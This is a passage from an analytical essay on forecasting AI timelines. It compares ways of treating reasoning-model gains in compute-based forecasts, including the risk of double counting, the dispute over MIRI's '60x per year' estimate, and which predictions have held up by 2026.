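F is the number of operations the model performs in one "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much as a person does in a second. H is the number of subjective seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model was an improvement. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of stretches of experience, each H subjective seconds long, that training requires. A model that thinks ten times longer about a problem has the same F, and the formula has no term for the extra running time.

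This omission matters less to someone who wants only a latest plausible date. Holden Karnofsky defended the method as a source of bounds in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. In the example, a useful second input can only make the date earlier, so (a) still gives the latest of the three dates.

### When the gain is counted twice

If the measured trend already includes reasoning training, a forecaster who also adds the tenfold gain counts that gain twice. Whether the trend includes it depends on the measurement method.

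The eight-month halving time comes from Ho and colleagues, whose data end in 2023. They also deliberately left out improvements made after pretraining, including chain-of-thought prompting and search, so adding a tenfold reasoning gain to their rate is legitimate. With this rate, (a) needs the further assumption that reasoning training replaced pretraining improvements that would otherwise have continued the trend.

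A trend fitted to more recent benchmark scores is different. Suppose that over two years pretraining algorithms become 8 times as efficient and reasoning training adds its factor of 10. An analyst who looks only at scores and training compute will measure an 80-fold gain, or 8.9-fold a year. In the example above, there are then three ways to continue:

- Separating the one-off gain from the trend gives October 2028, as in (b).
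- Extrapolating 8.9-fold a year gives March 2028, because this assumes another advance as large as reasoning training every two years.
- Extrapolating 8.9-fold a year and adding the tenfold gain gives July 2027, which is 15 months earlier than counting it once.

Ho's essay for Epoch AI gives a best guess of tenfold software progress a year, including progress in training after pretraining. Its appendix separately estimates a tenfold gain from early reasoning models. Both figures are reasonable, but a forecaster could easily make the mistake of combining them, which would count some of the same progress twice.

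### The dispute over "60× per year"

MIRI's December 2025 estimate led to a direct argument about this classification. MIRI divided an index that averages ten benchmarks into score levels. For each level, it found the models that had reached that score with less training compute than any before them, then fitted a line to show how fast the minimum compute was falling. The median rate across levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

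In the discussion that followed, a critic said these figures overstated progress, partly because the later models were more likely to have had reasoning training. The post's author replied that later models in an older dataset would have been more likely to use the transformer, and everyone would count that as algorithmic progress. The critic answered that the purpose was to track the cost of reaching a given level. Training compute had been a good proxy for that cost, but reasoning models move part of it to inference, so the comparison is no longer fair.

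Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small reasoning model, outperformed the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, released about seven and a half months earlier, with roughly a tenth of the training compute. As the critic would expect, the smaller model cost more to run because it wrote many more tokens per answer. But the base versions of the two models were about equally capable, so most of the saving in training compute did not come from thinking for longer.

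Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a better case for the critic. It scored about 50 on the index with reasoning on and 41 with it off. Anthropic trained the model only once, so training compute can't explain the difference.

The author left out inference costs because they seemed small compared with what a determined attacker could spend. One study put the cost of a successful software exploit at about $24. Leaving these costs out is sensible if the question is whether anyone at all can misuse a model. The critic replied that costs do matter for the hardest work that is currently worth paying for, and a forecast of economic effects depends on that work.

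The estimate also measures catch-up, the fall in compute needed to do something a model has already done. Followers can train on the output of earlier models, and they know the goal is achievable. A compute-anchored forecast is about a capability nobody has reached, so it needs the rate of progress at the frontier. Putting 60-fold a year into the example would give February 2027, but that is a catch-up rate.

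### How much the measured rate depends on choices

Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress vary widely even before anyone classifies reasoning models. Those in Epoch AI's review run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including their error ranges. A 2025 paper by Ho and others used three methods and got central estimates of about 6-fold, 10-fold and 20-fold. Fitting lines to small numbers of models can also produce absurd rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 240 million-fold, in a year.

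The estimated compute saving also depends on which training the analyst counts. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. The saving is more than thirtyfold if the analyst counts only DistilBERT's training, but it disappears if BERT's training is included.

Ho's 80% range for software progress is 2-fold to 50-fold a year. In the example, the slow end gives July 2030 and the fast end gives March 2027. This spread of more than three years is much larger than the 11 months between (a) and (b), so a forecaster choosing between those two would do better to work on estimating the underlying rate. The choice of (c) matters more, because a forecaster can't work out from that rate how much inference compute people will buy.

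### What newer forecasts predict

Some recent forecasts no longer start from a required amount of training compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) predicts METR's task horizon, the length of task that AI models complete half the time. In its forecasting model, the horizon depends on compute and algorithms, and algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which the paper tentatively attributes to growth in compute over the same period. If compute grows more slowly, the horizon should too. The forecast assumes that AI systems don't speed up their own software development enough to overcome this limit.

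This approach avoids the hardest step in Cotra's, estimating how much compute an unbuilt system would need. It also captures the gain from reasoning models without requiring anyone to classify it as a paradigm break or incremental progress, because longer tasks count regardless of what made them possible. Epoch AI's capabilities index can measure progress in the same way.

Double counting remains a problem, though a less visible one, because part of the recent trend in task horizons may reflect reinforcement learning's rapid growth from almost nothing.

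A forecast that follows (c) also needs a trend for the cost of using models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an estimate, based on the price of reaching a given benchmark score, that after allowing for cheaper hardware, efficiency improves about threefold a year. That is close to the usual figure for pretraining, but it applies to using models rather than training them, and the two rates may not stay close.

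### Is the disagreement only about words?

A sceptic could object that a forecaster who has the right numbers can ignore the label "paradigm break". The MIRI discussion gives this objection some support. The author and the critic disagreed about how to treat reasoning training, but they made nearly the same prediction of the smallest amount of training compute that would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp by 29 September 2026. DeepSeek had used an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 operations. The author predicted 1.9 × 10^23 and the critic about 3 × 10^23, and the critic's 80% range lay entirely inside the author's.

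Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, objected to Cotra's report that a paradigm shift would overtake her calculation, and that nobody could express such a shift as algorithmic progress. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten concluded that this hadn't happened. It accepted that task horizons began to rise faster around 2024, with the arrival of test-time compute, but considered the change too small to matter in a forecast that spans twelve orders of magnitude. It added that the change was in a parameter Cotra wasn't measuring.

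The arithmetic for (b) supports the first of these reasons, since a factor of ten is one order of magnitude out of twelve. The second reason is a weaker defence. If a parameter outside the forecast affects when a capability arrives, the forecast needs that parameter, as (c) claims.

The label can be dropped without much loss, but (a), (b) and (c) make different predictions, and some of them have already come due.

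| Entry | What it predicts | Result by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Part of the trend | Capability keeps its old relation to training compute and date | Doubtful: progress sped up, and GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 with less compute |
| (b) One-off gain | A jump, then the old pace | The jump occurred, but the old pace has not returned |
| (c) Second input | One trained model performs at different levels depending on its inference budget | Confirmed on many tasks with checkable answers |
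| (c) Second input | The faster pace ends when the new inputs reach their limits | Not yet clear |

The evidence against (a) is fairly good. Faster growth in training compute could explain an acceleration in benchmark scores, but not GPT-5's improvement. With a halving time of eight months, the compute needed for the same performance would have fallen by a factor of only 1.7 in the six months after GPT-4.5. GPT-5's improvement therefore fits (a) only if its training run was not much smaller than GPT-4.5's, and OpenAI hasn't published the training compute for either model.

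Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 can't distinguish (b) from (c), because GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model and a large gain would be expected under either entry. The later pace of improvement is more useful. Under (b), reasoning models should have improved at about the same rate as the models before them, yet on Epoch AI's index they have improved more than twice as fast. Several more one-off gains could reconcile this pace with (b), but a regular supply of such gains is itself a trend, and the forecaster would need to say how long it will last.

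The first prediction of (c) has the clearest result, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the simplest case. It is also the least surprising, since game-playing programs had behaved this way for decades. The prediction about limits is the harder test. Josh You forecast a slowdown for reinforcement learning, and this prediction extends it to inference compute.

A defender of (a) could still convert inference compute into an equivalent amount of training compute and call the total "effective compute". This works for past results, but a forecast would still depend on the second input, because the conversion rate varies with the kind of task and how much someone will pay to have it done. The forecaster would have to predict both.
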